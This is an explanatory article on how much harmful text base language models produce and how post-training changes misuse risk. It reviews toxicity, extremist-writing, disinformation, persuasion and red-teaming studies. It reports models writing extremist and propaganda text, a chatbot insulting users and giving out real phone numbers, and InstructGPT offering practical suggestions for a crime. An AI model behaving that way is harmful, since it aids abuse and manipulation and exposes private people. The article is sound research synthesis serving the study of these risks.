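# Harmful output from base language models and how much post-training protects against misuse

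## What a base model is and what it is compared with

A base model is a language model that has learned to predict text and has had no further training to act as an assistant. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start as base models. Their developers then train them to follow instructions and refuse requests that could cause harm. This later training is called post-training. Some developers publish the base model alongside the finished assistant, so anyone with enough hardware can run a model that has had no safety training, though some base models refuse harmful requests anyway. Since 2019, researchers have studied what harmful text base models produce and how much post-training protects against misuse. Their findings vary a good deal, partly because they compare different kinds of model and measure different things.

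### Prediction and sampling

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens t₁, t₂, …, tᵢ, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, the developer feeds in real text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (Millière, 2023) describes this process as a gradual reduction of prediction error. Training lowers the sum of −log p(tᵢ₊₁ | t₁, …, tᵢ) over the training text. This sum does not measure whether a passage is true, kind or safe to publish.

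Software generates text by drawing one token from the model's probabilities, adding it to the end of the sequence and repeating the step, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and lower values favour the most likely tokens. At any temperature above zero, the same prompt can lead to different outputs, so a statement that a model "produces" harmful text is a statement about how often it does so.

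### From pretraining to post-training

The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers that publish their whole training recipe. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of each stage for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining used another 100 billion, which the team selected for code, mathematics and question answering. A third stage, of 50 or 100 billion tokens, taught the models to handle long documents. All three stages use next-token prediction, and together they produce Olmo 3 Base. They took about 47 days of computing for the larger model, compared with roughly nine for post-training.

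Midtraining makes the line between base models and assistants less clear. Olmo 3 Base is a base model by any ordinary definition, but it was trained on a fair amount of assistant-like text. The Olmo team deliberately included instructions with responses in the midtraining mix, along with "thinking traces", which are worked reasoning of the kind an assistant writes before it answers. In a comparison on an intermediate version of the mix, including this material raised the average score on the team's base-model tests from 48.8 to 50.7, and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. When the instruction examples contained the special markers that separate turns in a chat, the model produced those markers in its output. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems then fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring software could no longer read the answers. The team removed the markers and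 kept the examples.

*OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term "mid-training" to a reported mention in an OpenAI job description from mid-2024, and notes that no precise definition is widely agreed. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) define it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually with more specialised data mixed with general text. In experiments on models of at most 1 billion parameters, they found that a broad mix of instructions did very little for later fine-tuning, whereas code data helped with coding tasks and mathematics data helped with mathematics tasks. The effect of instruction data on a base model may therefore depend on the model's size and on the other data in the mix.

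Post-training took its familiar shape with InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of its base model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out three steps:

1. People wrote examples of good responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. People ranked alternative outputs for a further 33,000 prompts, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences.
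3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the first model so that its outputs scored higher with the reward model.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that post-training used less than 2% of the computing and data that pretraining had used, and describes the effect as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had. If so, a model acquires most of its information about dangerous subjects in pretraining. The description fits current models less well than those of 2022, because post-training now also builds reasoning ability. Ettinger and colleagues saw gains at every stage of post-training.

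Developers can train refusal as a separate part of post-training. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company first fine-tuned the model on examples of reasoning about its refusal policy, then used reinforcement learning on benign and harmful queries to help it better distinguish between them.

### Completion and assistance

If someone types only a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, an assistant explains the Moon landing. A base model may do that too, or it may repeat the request or continue with a list of similar ones. Fortune (2022) described GPT-3 as liable to produce such a list. All three responses are normal for a base model. On the web, the request could easily appear in a list of exercises for teachers, which would naturally continue with another exercise. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions*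 (2022) that GPT-3 was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". InstructGPT, given the same request, replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see.

Completion means continuing a text as its source probably would, and assistance means doing what the user asks and giving an answer they can act on. A completion also assists the user when a good answer is the likely next passage. A user can make that more likely by writing the request as part of a dialogue. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a base model prompted this way already works as a rudimentary assistant, and that a finished assistant also produces its replies by continuing a dialogue. Post-training has changed which continuations are probable. The simulator account of base models takes this idea much further.

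Base models differ in how often they answer a bare question. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which several base models were given 500 mathematics questions and another model judged whether each output attempted an answer or continued the text. Given only the question, the base models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family attempted an answer every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base did so least often, which led the team to call it a "nearly pure" base model. Both it and Meta's Llama model answered more often when the question was placed in a suitable dialogue. The likely explanation for Qwen is question-and-answer text in its pretraining data. Qwen's developers have acknowledged using such text for the mathematics models, but the rest of the explanation is the team's hypothesis. The rates may not carry over to other subjects, but they make it hard to treat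 "base model" as a single experimental condition, since one base model may behave much like an assistant while another mostly continues the text.

### Papers that use "base" for something else

The term "base model" is a bigger source of confusion. Researchers who fine-tune a model often call their starting point the "base model", even when it is a released chat assistant with all its safety training in place. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) uses the term this way. Its "base models" had an average harmfulness of only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 when tested on 320 prompts meant to provoke abuse, stereotypes or harmful advice. The average rose to 0.71 after the models were fine-tuned on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions.

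The first figure is for GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions as OpenAI offers them to customers, so it has no bearing on pretrained models. Vaugrante and colleagues were studying the effects of their own fine-tuning, and the comparison is sound for that purpose. Out of context, though, the figure could be mistaken for good evidence that base models are nearly harmless.

Papers outside safety research also use "base" for models that have been through post-training. *Absolute Zero* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct among its "specialized base model variants", although "Instruct" in the name marks a post-trained model. Readers can usually work out whether a model is a true base model by finding its exact name in the methods section and checking whether its developer released a version from before post-training. Often the developer did not. Ettinger and colleagues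 note that Qwen 3 32B has no released base model, so the word must have another meaning in any study that reports results for a "base" Qwen 3 32B.

### The four conditions

Evidence on misuse comes from four kinds of system.

| Condition | Training to follow instructions | Training to refuse | Protections outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None, beyond what midtraining included | None | None |
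| Helpful-only model | Yes | None | None |
| Safety-trained model | Yes | Yes | None |
| Safety-trained model with deployment safeguards | Yes | Yes | Filters, monitoring, account bans |

Developers rarely release helpful-only models to the public. They keep them for testing, because a model's refusals show little about what it could do if it complied. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a helpful-only version, and says that outside evaluators may receive models with harmlessness training, models without it, or both.

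The same document illustrates the difference between the last two rows. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters. Fable, which is open to everyone, runs behind additional safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these for the vetted users of Mythos. The card reports that Mythos refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Those refusals come from training, so where the card describes Mythos as having "no safeguards", the phrase can only refer to the additional ones. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it themselves gets the training without the additional safeguards.

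"Without post-training" describes the first row and "without safety training" describes the second, though the phrases sound alike. A base model lacks both the habit of following instructions, which makes it harder to misuse, and the habit of refusing harmful ones, which makes it easier to misuse. When OpenAI released InstructGPT, it acknowledged that models that follow instructions better may be more open to misuse. It said the remedy is to have them refuse certain instructions, which it called an open research problem.

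The measured effect of post-training depends on which models a study compares. Suppose that out of 100 harmful requests, a base model gives a usable answer to 30, a helpful-only model to 90 and a safety-trained model to 5. Instruction training has then added 60 usable answers and refusal training has removed 85, for a net reduction of 25. A study that compares only the base model with the safety-trained model would find the net reduction but miss the two larger effects. Anyone who has the parameters of a published base model can also train it further, so 30 is not an upper limit on the usable answers it can be made to give.

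### Engagement, usefulness and uplift

Studies also differ in what they count. The simplest measure is whether the model engages with the request, which researchers often approximate for assistants by counting refusals. Refusal counts work badly for base models, because a model that responds to a harmful request with six more like it has neither refused nor helped. They are becoming a coarse measure for assistants too. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI says that models have traditionally learned either to help as fully as possible or to refuse outright, and introduces "safe-completions" as an alternative. A reply that discusses a subject but leaves out the dangerous detail counts as engagement, though it may be of no use to an attacker.

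An answer is useful if it is correct, complete and specific enough to act on. The mathematics study by Liu, Chen and colleagues shows that engagement and usefulness can differ widely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempted an answer to every bare question, but it averaged only 38.2% correct on five standard mathematics tests, again with no framing. Many safety papers report a harmfulness rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which a judge rates the output as harmful. This rate measures something between engagement and usefulness, depending on what the judge has been told to look for. A judge with no expertise in chemistry may well give a confident, wrong answer the same mark as a correct one.

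Sampling also affects the rate of harmful output. Vaugrante and colleagues drew ten replies to each prompt and kept only the most harmful one. This is a reasonable way to look for a model's worst behaviour, but the resulting rate can't be compared with one from single replies. If each reply has an independent 5% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one in ten is harmful is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

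Uplift is the hardest of these to measure and the closest to what people worry about. It is the difference between how well people do a task with the model and how well they do it with the other resources they have, usually the internet. An accurate answer that copies the first page of search results provides almost none. But a model can still help with public information by saving someone a long search. Millière notes that GPT-4 could supply accurate information in risky domains that was public but difficult to find. Uplift also depends on who is asking. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological risk concerns meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background in making a known weapon, and its higher one concerns a model that could substitute for rare experts.

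Anthropic's tests of whether its models could run online influence campaigns involve all of these measures. The finished version of Claude Opus 5 refused, but Anthropic found that the helpful-only version was well below the ability needed to run such a campaign on its own, so the refusal withheld little capability. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 later scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the campaign's targets were simulated. The score therefore does not show how many real people the campaign would have persuaded.

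## Toxic, extremist and propaganda text from the first large models, 2019–2021

The earliest research on misuse dealt with base models because there was little else to study. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Plain GPT-3 remained the default in OpenAI's API, which lets outside software send text to its models, until InstructGPT replaced it in January 2022. OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's parameters, and access came with toxicity filters and other restrictions. GPT-3 was therefore a base model behind deployment safeguards, which is not one of the four conditions set out earlier. Most of the researchers discussed here had special access from OpenAI, so we can learn more from their results about the model than about what an ordinary customer could have done with it.

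### Toxic completions

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how often five base models continued web text with something abusive. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored each with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. "Toxic" here means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make people leave a discussion. The team drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scoring range, cut each in half and used the first half as a prompt. About 22,000 prompts scored 0.5 or more, which the team counted as toxic, and about 77,000 scored less. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt.

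GPT-3 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the non-toxic ones. The version of GPT-2 in the test had nearly the same rates, 88% and 48%, with less than a thousandth as many parameters.

These percentages are easy to misread because a prompt counts if just one of its 25 continuations is toxic. As in the earlier example of ten replies, a small chance for each continuation becomes a much larger chance for the whole set. If each continuation had a 2.7% chance of being toxic, half of the prompts would count. The chance that would produce the percentage for toxic prompts is 7.8%. The true average shares of toxic continuations can't be lower than these values, and they will be higher if some prompts lead to toxic text nearly every time.

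The non-toxic prompts were not a fair sample of harmless writing either. Half of the source sentences scored as toxic when complete, compared with about 2% of documents in the web collection they came from. Only 22,000 of the prompts were toxic, so at least a third of the "non-toxic" ones must be the openings of toxic sentences. Some break off after an opening quotation mark or partway through a phrase that often ends in an insult. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a later Google model, notes that this sampling also raises the toxicity of the human-written continuations. The 50% figure for GPT-3 is good evidence that the model could produce abusive text without an abusive prompt, but it is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users would have seen this.

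The classifier overrates the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority identity and of text in African American English. The researchers judged 100 GPT-2 outputs themselves and agreed with the classifier on 80. Because it measures rudeness, it may well give a low score to a false news article written in a calm tone.

The toxicity came from the training data. About 4% of the documents in GPT-2's training text scored as toxic, and at least 63,000 had appeared on forums that Reddit banned or restricted. Even with no prompt, all five models could be expected to produce a toxic passage within 100 attempts. A prompt made this more likely, and *GLaM* reports that the toxicity of that model's continuations closely followed that of the prompt, as one would expect from a model trained to continue text as its source would.

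Gehman and colleagues also tried to make GPT-2 less toxic. Blocking a list of swearwords and slurs lowered the rate on non-toxic prompts only from 48% to 43%. Further next-token training on non-toxic documents lowered it to 23%, and lowered the rate on toxic prompts from 88% to 59%. This second reduction came from a better choice of training text, and the result was still a base model that had not been taught to refuse anything.

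### Extremist writing

An extremist group could do little with a rude fragment of 20 tokens. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, looked at longer texts. Their centre at the Middlebury Institute, which studies terrorism and extremism, had already tested GPT-2 in 2019. To get convincing extremist text, the team had to train GPT-2 for a further 10 to 12 hours on manifestos by mass shooters, using a modest rented machine. The trained model wrote everything in the style of a manifesto, and the team could not easily switch it from one ideology to another.

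GPT-3 could pick up a style and a viewpoint from a few samples, without further training. It imitated manifestos, forum discussions with several participants, and the beliefs of followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory. It could also write extremist text in Russian, with more grammatical mistakes than in English. It answered plain questions about QAnon neutrally and mostly accurately, but gave conspiratorial answers to the same questions when the preceding text was conspiratorial.

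McGuffie and Newhouse took their examples from the first or second attempt at each prompt, to avoid picking out lucky results. They gave no success rates and did not test the text on readers. Instead, they assessed the risk of radicalisation by looking for features that earlier research had linked to it, such as a strong group identity and the appearance of a large movement. Their study is reasonable evidence that GPT-3 had made extremist text much easier to produce, but weak evidence that the text would have recruited anyone. They recommended a survey to find out how believable the text was, and thought that extremists' distrust of outsiders might reduce its effect.

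### Six disinformation tasks

*Truth, Lies and Automation*, published in 2021 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covered more of the work that goes into a disinformation campaign by testing GPT-3 on six tasks.

| Task | How GPT-3 did, in CSET's judgement |
|---|---|
| Writing many short messages on one theme | Very well, with little human involvement |
| Developing a headline into a medium-length story | Well, but consistently only after further training |
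| Rewriting a news article with a new slant | Reasonably well, in a small test |
| Inventing new conspiracy narratives | Matched the style of QAnon easily; effect on followers unknown |
| Writing divisive messages for a particular group | Credible messages within minutes when working with a person; used stereotypes and racist language |
| Changing people's views | Moved survey answers on two foreign-policy questions, with people choosing the messages |

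GPT-3 did not fail outright at any of the six, but it did worse as texts got longer. An article reposted by CSET, based on an interview with the study's co-author Drew Lohn, describes a test in which GPT-3 wrote articles in the style of three news outlets. CSET's classifier labeled only 52% of its New York Times attempts as matching the paper's style. GPT-2, an older model, did significantly better after further training. GPT-3's reasoning tended to break down in texts longer than a few paragraphs. It was also easier to steer with extreme headlines than with neutral ones, which produced more varied and less consistent articles.

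People wrote the prompts and often selected the output. In the survey, the share of respondents opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected, so the result reflects the model and its editors together. CSET considered its findings a low estimate because a real adversary would have more resources and fewer scruples. But it did not expect full automation. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes the report's conclusion that no existing autonomous system could replace the whole of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind a large disinformation campaign around the 2016 US election.

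### The propaganda experiment

The best evidence from this period on how such text affected readers was published later. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 8,221 US adults in December 2021. The study started from six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with Iran or Russia. GPT-3 was given each article's main point and samples of similar writing, and wrote three new articles on the same topic. The team discarded articles that were too short or too long and used the rest as generated.

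The researchers summed up the main claim of each original propaganda article in a sentence, for instance that most US drone strikes in the Middle East have targeted civilians. Each respondent rated four claims without reading anything and the other two after reading an article, either the original or GPT-3's version.

| What respondents had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
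| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, minus two that failed to make the claim | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, after a fluent English speaker edited the input | 46.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, edited input, best of three on each topic | 52.7% |

Unedited GPT-3 articles raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, compared with 23 for the originals. Removing the two articles that missed the point, or improving the English in the input, narrowed the gap enough that it was not statistically significant. The 52.7% figure is less reliable. Goldstein and colleagues chose the "best" article on each topic by its results in the same survey, so some of those articles probably scored highest by chance. A propagandist would have to guess which article was best or pay to test them.

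The model was a base model. The paper names it as GPT-3 davinci, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* (2023) lists davinci among the "base GPT-3 models" and an instruction-trained version separately. OpenAI's *davinci-002*, the documentation page for davinci's replacement, says that GPT base models "are not trained with instruction following".

This experiment comes closest to measuring uplift from a base model, because it compares GPT-3's articles with ones that real propagandists wrote without it. It doesn't quite measure uplift, because nobody in it was trying to complete a task, whereas the later biology trials gave some people a model and others only the internet. GPT-3's unedited articles were also slightly less persuasive than the originals, so any benefit to a propagandist would have come mainly from saving labour.

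Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked out when such a saving would occur. Suppose that a writer earns w an hour and produces L posts an hour, so that each post costs w/L. With a model, the same person reviews drafts α times as fast as they could write them, a share p of the drafts is usable, and each draft costs C to generate. The model saves money when

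(w/(αL) + C) / p < w/L.

Since C is tiny compared with wages, this is roughly the condition α > 1/p. Someone who reviews four times as fast as they write breaks even when one draft in four is usable. Musser estimated the threshold at about 25%, and a highly reliable model could cut the cost of writing by up to 70%. In the propaganda experiment, 16 of the 18 GPT-3 articles (89%) made the intended claim, far above the 25% threshold. The comparison is inexact because the cost model describes short social media posts, and articles take longer to check. The cost model also leaves out fake accounts and distribution, which can cost more than the writing.

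### Harms of style and harms of instruction

Abuse, extremist manifestos and propaganda do their damage by reading like other texts of their kind. There are many ways to write an insulting post or a slanted article, and the web is full of examples. A factual mistake seldom spoils the effect. CSET similarly argued that GPT-3's lack of focus and tendency towards extreme views mattered less in disinformation than they would elsewhere. A base model can therefore produce this kind of harmful text simply by continuing a prompt, without any training to assist.

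Harmful instructions are different because they depend on accuracy. Directions for making a weapon are dangerous only if someone can follow them successfully, and one wrong step may make them useless. GPT-3 often made mistakes. Lohn found that it could recite the laws of thermodynamics but would set up some word problems correctly and then get the answer wrong. A few manifestos combine the two kinds of harm by including advice on weapons along with the justification for using them. A base model could plausibly imitate the justification well and the advice badly.

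Propaganda depends on more than style. It also has to keep to its point, and two of GPT-3's 18 articles did not. Training a model to follow instructions should help with that, so it may make the model better at propaganda, even though Axios reported that such training made InstructGPT's ordinary output slightly less toxic. But the studies from 2019 to 2021 dealt almost entirely with harms of style, so their alarming results provide little evidence about whether a base model could have helped someone carry out a difficult technical task.

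### What later research found about persuasion

Later experiments, mostly on post-trained models, suggest that writing a short persuasive message does not require a very capable model. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) showed 25,982 US adults messages from 24 models or from people. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by about 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters did about as well as Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and the human writers. Larger models were more persuasive than the smallest ones, but this advantage largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether a model wrote coherently and kept to the assigned position. This fits the GPT-3 results, because a model that can write a competent article on the right side of an issue already has most of the ability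 needed to write a persuasive static message.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 later models on 76,977 UK adults and found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. Post-training mattered more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, while the researchers predicted a gain of only 1.6 points from ten times as much pretraining compute. They also trained a separate model to pick the most persuasive of several candidate replies, which raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o.

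The most persuasive models made more factual claims, and those claims were less often accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Deliberate lying did not seem to help, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. Persuading someone in conversation depends on responding to what they say, which is closer to what an assistant does than to completing text. We therefore can't infer from the GPT-3 studies how persuasive a base model would be in a long discussion.

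Not all results agree. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes research in which neither tailored messages nor conversations persuaded people more than a single basic argument. Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that instructions to focus on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made GPT much less persuasive. Survey answers may also be a poor predictor of behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI led people to sign real petitions and give money to charity, but found no correlation between a conversation's effect on attitudes and its effect on behaviour. The propaganda experiment measured only attitudes, immediately after participants read the text.

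Evidence from real campaigns is better on how AI affects the production of propaganda than on whether that propaganda persuades people. *Generative propaganda* found that a website in a state-backed disinformation campaign published more articles on a wider range of topics after it adopted AI tools. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) identified machine-written articles in another campaign partly from prompts its operators had accidentally left in the text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still reports limited evidence that such material works outside the laboratory.

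## The first comparisons of plain and trained models, 2021–2022

Most studies of GPT-2 and GPT-3 tested only base models, so they revealed little about the effect of post-training. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first substantial comparisons of base and post-trained models in 2021 and 2022. A base model may not answer a message at all, so researchers who wanted people to talk to one first had to make it act as an assistant without post-training.

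### Example dialogues in place of training

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) got a language model to reply as an assistant without changing its parameters. They placed 14 invented conversations (about 4,600 words in all) before the user's words. The assistant in each conversation is polite, helpful and accurate, so the most likely next passage is another reply from the same sort of assistant.

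None of the 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the Anthropic team noticed that models given these conversations often avoided harmful behaviour. This may be because polite and accurate helpers in ordinary writing seldom assist with crimes. To test harmlessness, the team also wrote roughly fifty pairs of replies and checked which reply in each pair a model favoured. With the conversations, larger models tended to favour the better reply more often than smaller ones. But the test only involves choosing between replies that someone else has written, so a model that passes it might still write something harmful itself.

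To test what the models wrote, the team gave them 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations with an automatic toxicity detector. Without the dialogues, toxicity rose steadily with model size on both sets of prompts. The dialogues reduced toxicity on both sets, and on toxic prompts they reduced it more for larger models. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that other methods, such as further training on non-toxic text, could lower these scores much more.

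They also found a way to build the effect of the dialogues into the model, which they called context distillation. Let C be the example dialogues, X a passage of other text, p₀ the original model and p_θ the model in training. The training minimises

D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) ),

a measure of how far the new model's predictions without the dialogues differ from the original model's predictions with them. This is not the same as training on the dialogues themselves. A model that has just read the numbers 1 to 63 expects 64 next. A model trained on that list does not expect to see 64 straight away, because it has only learned that such lists are more common. The distilled models had about the same toxicity as the prompted ones, although people who compared their replies slightly preferred the prompted version.

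The human comparisons did not include a base model without example dialogue, because it would have been very unlikely to keep to the format of a conversation. The closest substitute was a model given one example dialogue.

### Offensive replies to ordinary questions

DeepMind used the same approach to turn Gopher, its base model with 280 billion parameters, into a chatbot. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) measured how often the chatbot's replies were offensive. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. Gopher also generated the questions used in the attack, half a million that might open a conversation. A smaller model, trained on conversations that people had labelled, marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive.

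Only about 2.3% of the questions were offensive, so by the classifier's count more than a third of the offensive replies must have followed inoffensive questions. Some replies insulted the user, and others repeated jokes from the training data. Training the attacking model to provoke offensive replies raised the share of offensive replies above 40%, though by then most of its questions were variations on one theme. In longer conversations with a hostile partner, the chatbot tended to become more offensive over time, and one offensive reply made another more likely. One would expect this of a base model, because its earlier replies become part of the text it continues.

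The 3.7% figure is based on single replies, while the 50% that Gehman and colleagues reported for GPT-3 on non-toxic prompts is based on the worst of 25, so the two can't be compared. Perez and colleagues warned that a flawed classifier could raise false alarms and miss real failures. They did not test a post-trained model on the same questions, so their study gives no estimate of how much post-training would have helped.

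It did find one kind of harm that depends on accuracy, which was giving out real phone numbers. When asked 100,000 questions about phone numbers, the chatbot gave 2,790 different numbers, 479 of which appeared in its training data. Some were real people's mobile numbers.

### Attacks by crowdworkers

Anthropic ran a much larger test with human attackers, paying 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to get an AI assistant to say harmful things (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). The workers made 38,961 attempts, each a conversation that usually lasted one to four turns. At every turn, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, then rated the whole attempt at the end from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

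Workers did not know which model they were attacking. There were four types, each in sizes of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

| Type | How the researchers made it an assistant | Attempts, all sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | One example conversation before the worker's words | 5,152 |
| Prompted | Fourteen example conversations | 21,957 |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model wrote 16 replies, and a reward model selected the two least harmful | 3,981 |
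| RLHF | Reinforcement learning trained the prompted model to score well with the reward model | 7,871 |

RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the method OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. The reward model here was trained on people's choices about both helpfulness and harm. The largest prompted model accounts for nearly half of all attempts because its conversations were needed to train the reward model.

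By the workers' own ratings, about 35% of attempts succeeded overall. The plain and prompted models were about equally easy to attack. The rejection sampling model was the hardest to attack, though the researchers thought this was partly because its replies tended to be evasive. None of the four types became clearly easier or harder to attack as model size increased.

The study's best-known finding, that RLHF models become harder to attack as they get larger, comes from a second measure. The researchers had the reward model score every reply for harmlessness and took the worst score in each conversation. On this measure the RLHF models improved with size, and at 52 billion parameters they matched rejection sampling. The other three types changed little with size. But RLHF had trained the models to get high scores from this kind of reward model, so, as Ganguli and colleagues point out, good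 scores were expected. A model can learn to score well without becoming equally hard for a person to exploit. The workers' ratings are the more independent measure, and they did not show the same trend, which weakens the claim about size.

The lack of a clear difference between plain and prompted models surprised the researchers, because the same dialogues had reduced toxicity in the earlier tests. They suggested that fixed prompts from web text are less challenging than a person who adapts to each reply. The baseline may also matter. The "plain" model was also given one example of an assistant conversation, compared with fourteen for the prompted model. The thirteen extra polite conversations apparently gave little protection against a determined person, but the experiment did not test how a base model responds to a harmful request without any example.

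About 50 of the workers made some 80% of the attempts, but the main results held when the researchers adjusted for differences in the workers' skill. Disagreement about what counts as success is more troubling. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 conversations, and the agreement score among their ratings and the original worker's was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised the score only to 0.49.

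### InstructGPT under three instructions

OpenAI compared the models by having each one continue pieces of web text, so no conversation was needed. Ouyang and colleagues took 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, spread about evenly from mild to very toxic, and tested each model with no instruction, with an instruction to be respectful, and with an instruction to be biased and offensive. The table gives the average toxicity score of the continuations, from 0 to 1, for the models with 175 billion parameters. The middle column shows a version trained to imitate people's example responses, without reinforcement learning.

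| Instruction | GPT-3 | Imitation only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

With no instruction about tone, InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3. It was less toxic than GPT-3 when both were told to be respectful, and considerably more toxic when both were told to be offensive. The instruction to be respectful had almost no effect on GPT-3, and its toxicity scores under the two instructions differed by only 0.052, compared with 0.204 for InstructGPT. Post-training had made the model about four times as responsive to instructions about tone, which helped users who wanted abusive text as well as those who wanted polite text.

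The imitation-only model also follows instructions, yet it was less toxic than GPT-3 even when told to be offensive, so the increase came with reinforcement learning. OpenAI had told the people who ranked outputs for training to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, so the reward model learned to favour responses that did as the user asked. The imitation-only model may have been less toxic only because it was less capable, since raters found its continuations the least natural and the researchers suspected that many were very short or broken. The gap between InstructGPT and GPT-3 under the offensive instruction also varied with model size. At 1.3 billion parameters InstructGPT scored only slightly higher (0.263 against 0.250), while at 6 billion it scored 0.512 against 0.261, a wider gap than at 175 billion.

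People checked the outputs for the first two instructions and agreed with the classifier's overall results. The result for the offensive instruction appears to come from the classifier alone, though a gap this large is unlikely to be an artefact.

The table probably understates what a skilled user could do with GPT-3. A base model responds better to examples than to instructions, and McGuffie and Newhouse had already got extremist text from GPT-3 by showing it a few samples. Users of InstructGPT did not need to know this technique. Ouyang and colleagues gave both models a question about how to commit a petty crime. GPT-3 continued with a list of other questions, some of them about crimes, while InstructGPT answered with practical suggestions. The researchers chose the question to illustrate this behavior but did not select among the outputs. They call the tendency to follow harmful instructions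 perhaps the greatest limitation of their models.

### Helpfulness without harmlessness

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) separated the two aims of post-training, helpfulness and harmlessness, more clearly. Crowdworkers produced two sets of comparisons. In one, they asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, so that the reward model could learn to score such replies lower. Some models were trained on only the first set and others on both. The models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful replies.

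A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at identifying the less harmful of two replies, and one trained only on harmlessness did equally badly at identifying the more helpful. If someone asks for help with a robbery, a good plan is the most helpful answer and also the most harmful, so a model that learns to maximise helpfulness alone will give the plan. Reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness could handle both kinds of request, and larger ones did so better.

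Bai and colleagues point out that InstructGPT had no harmlessness training. It was therefore close to a helpful-only model, whereas Anthropic's RLHF models in the crowdworker study were safety-trained. This difference explains why OpenAI found that post-training could make a model more toxic on request, while Anthropic found that it could make a model less harmful.

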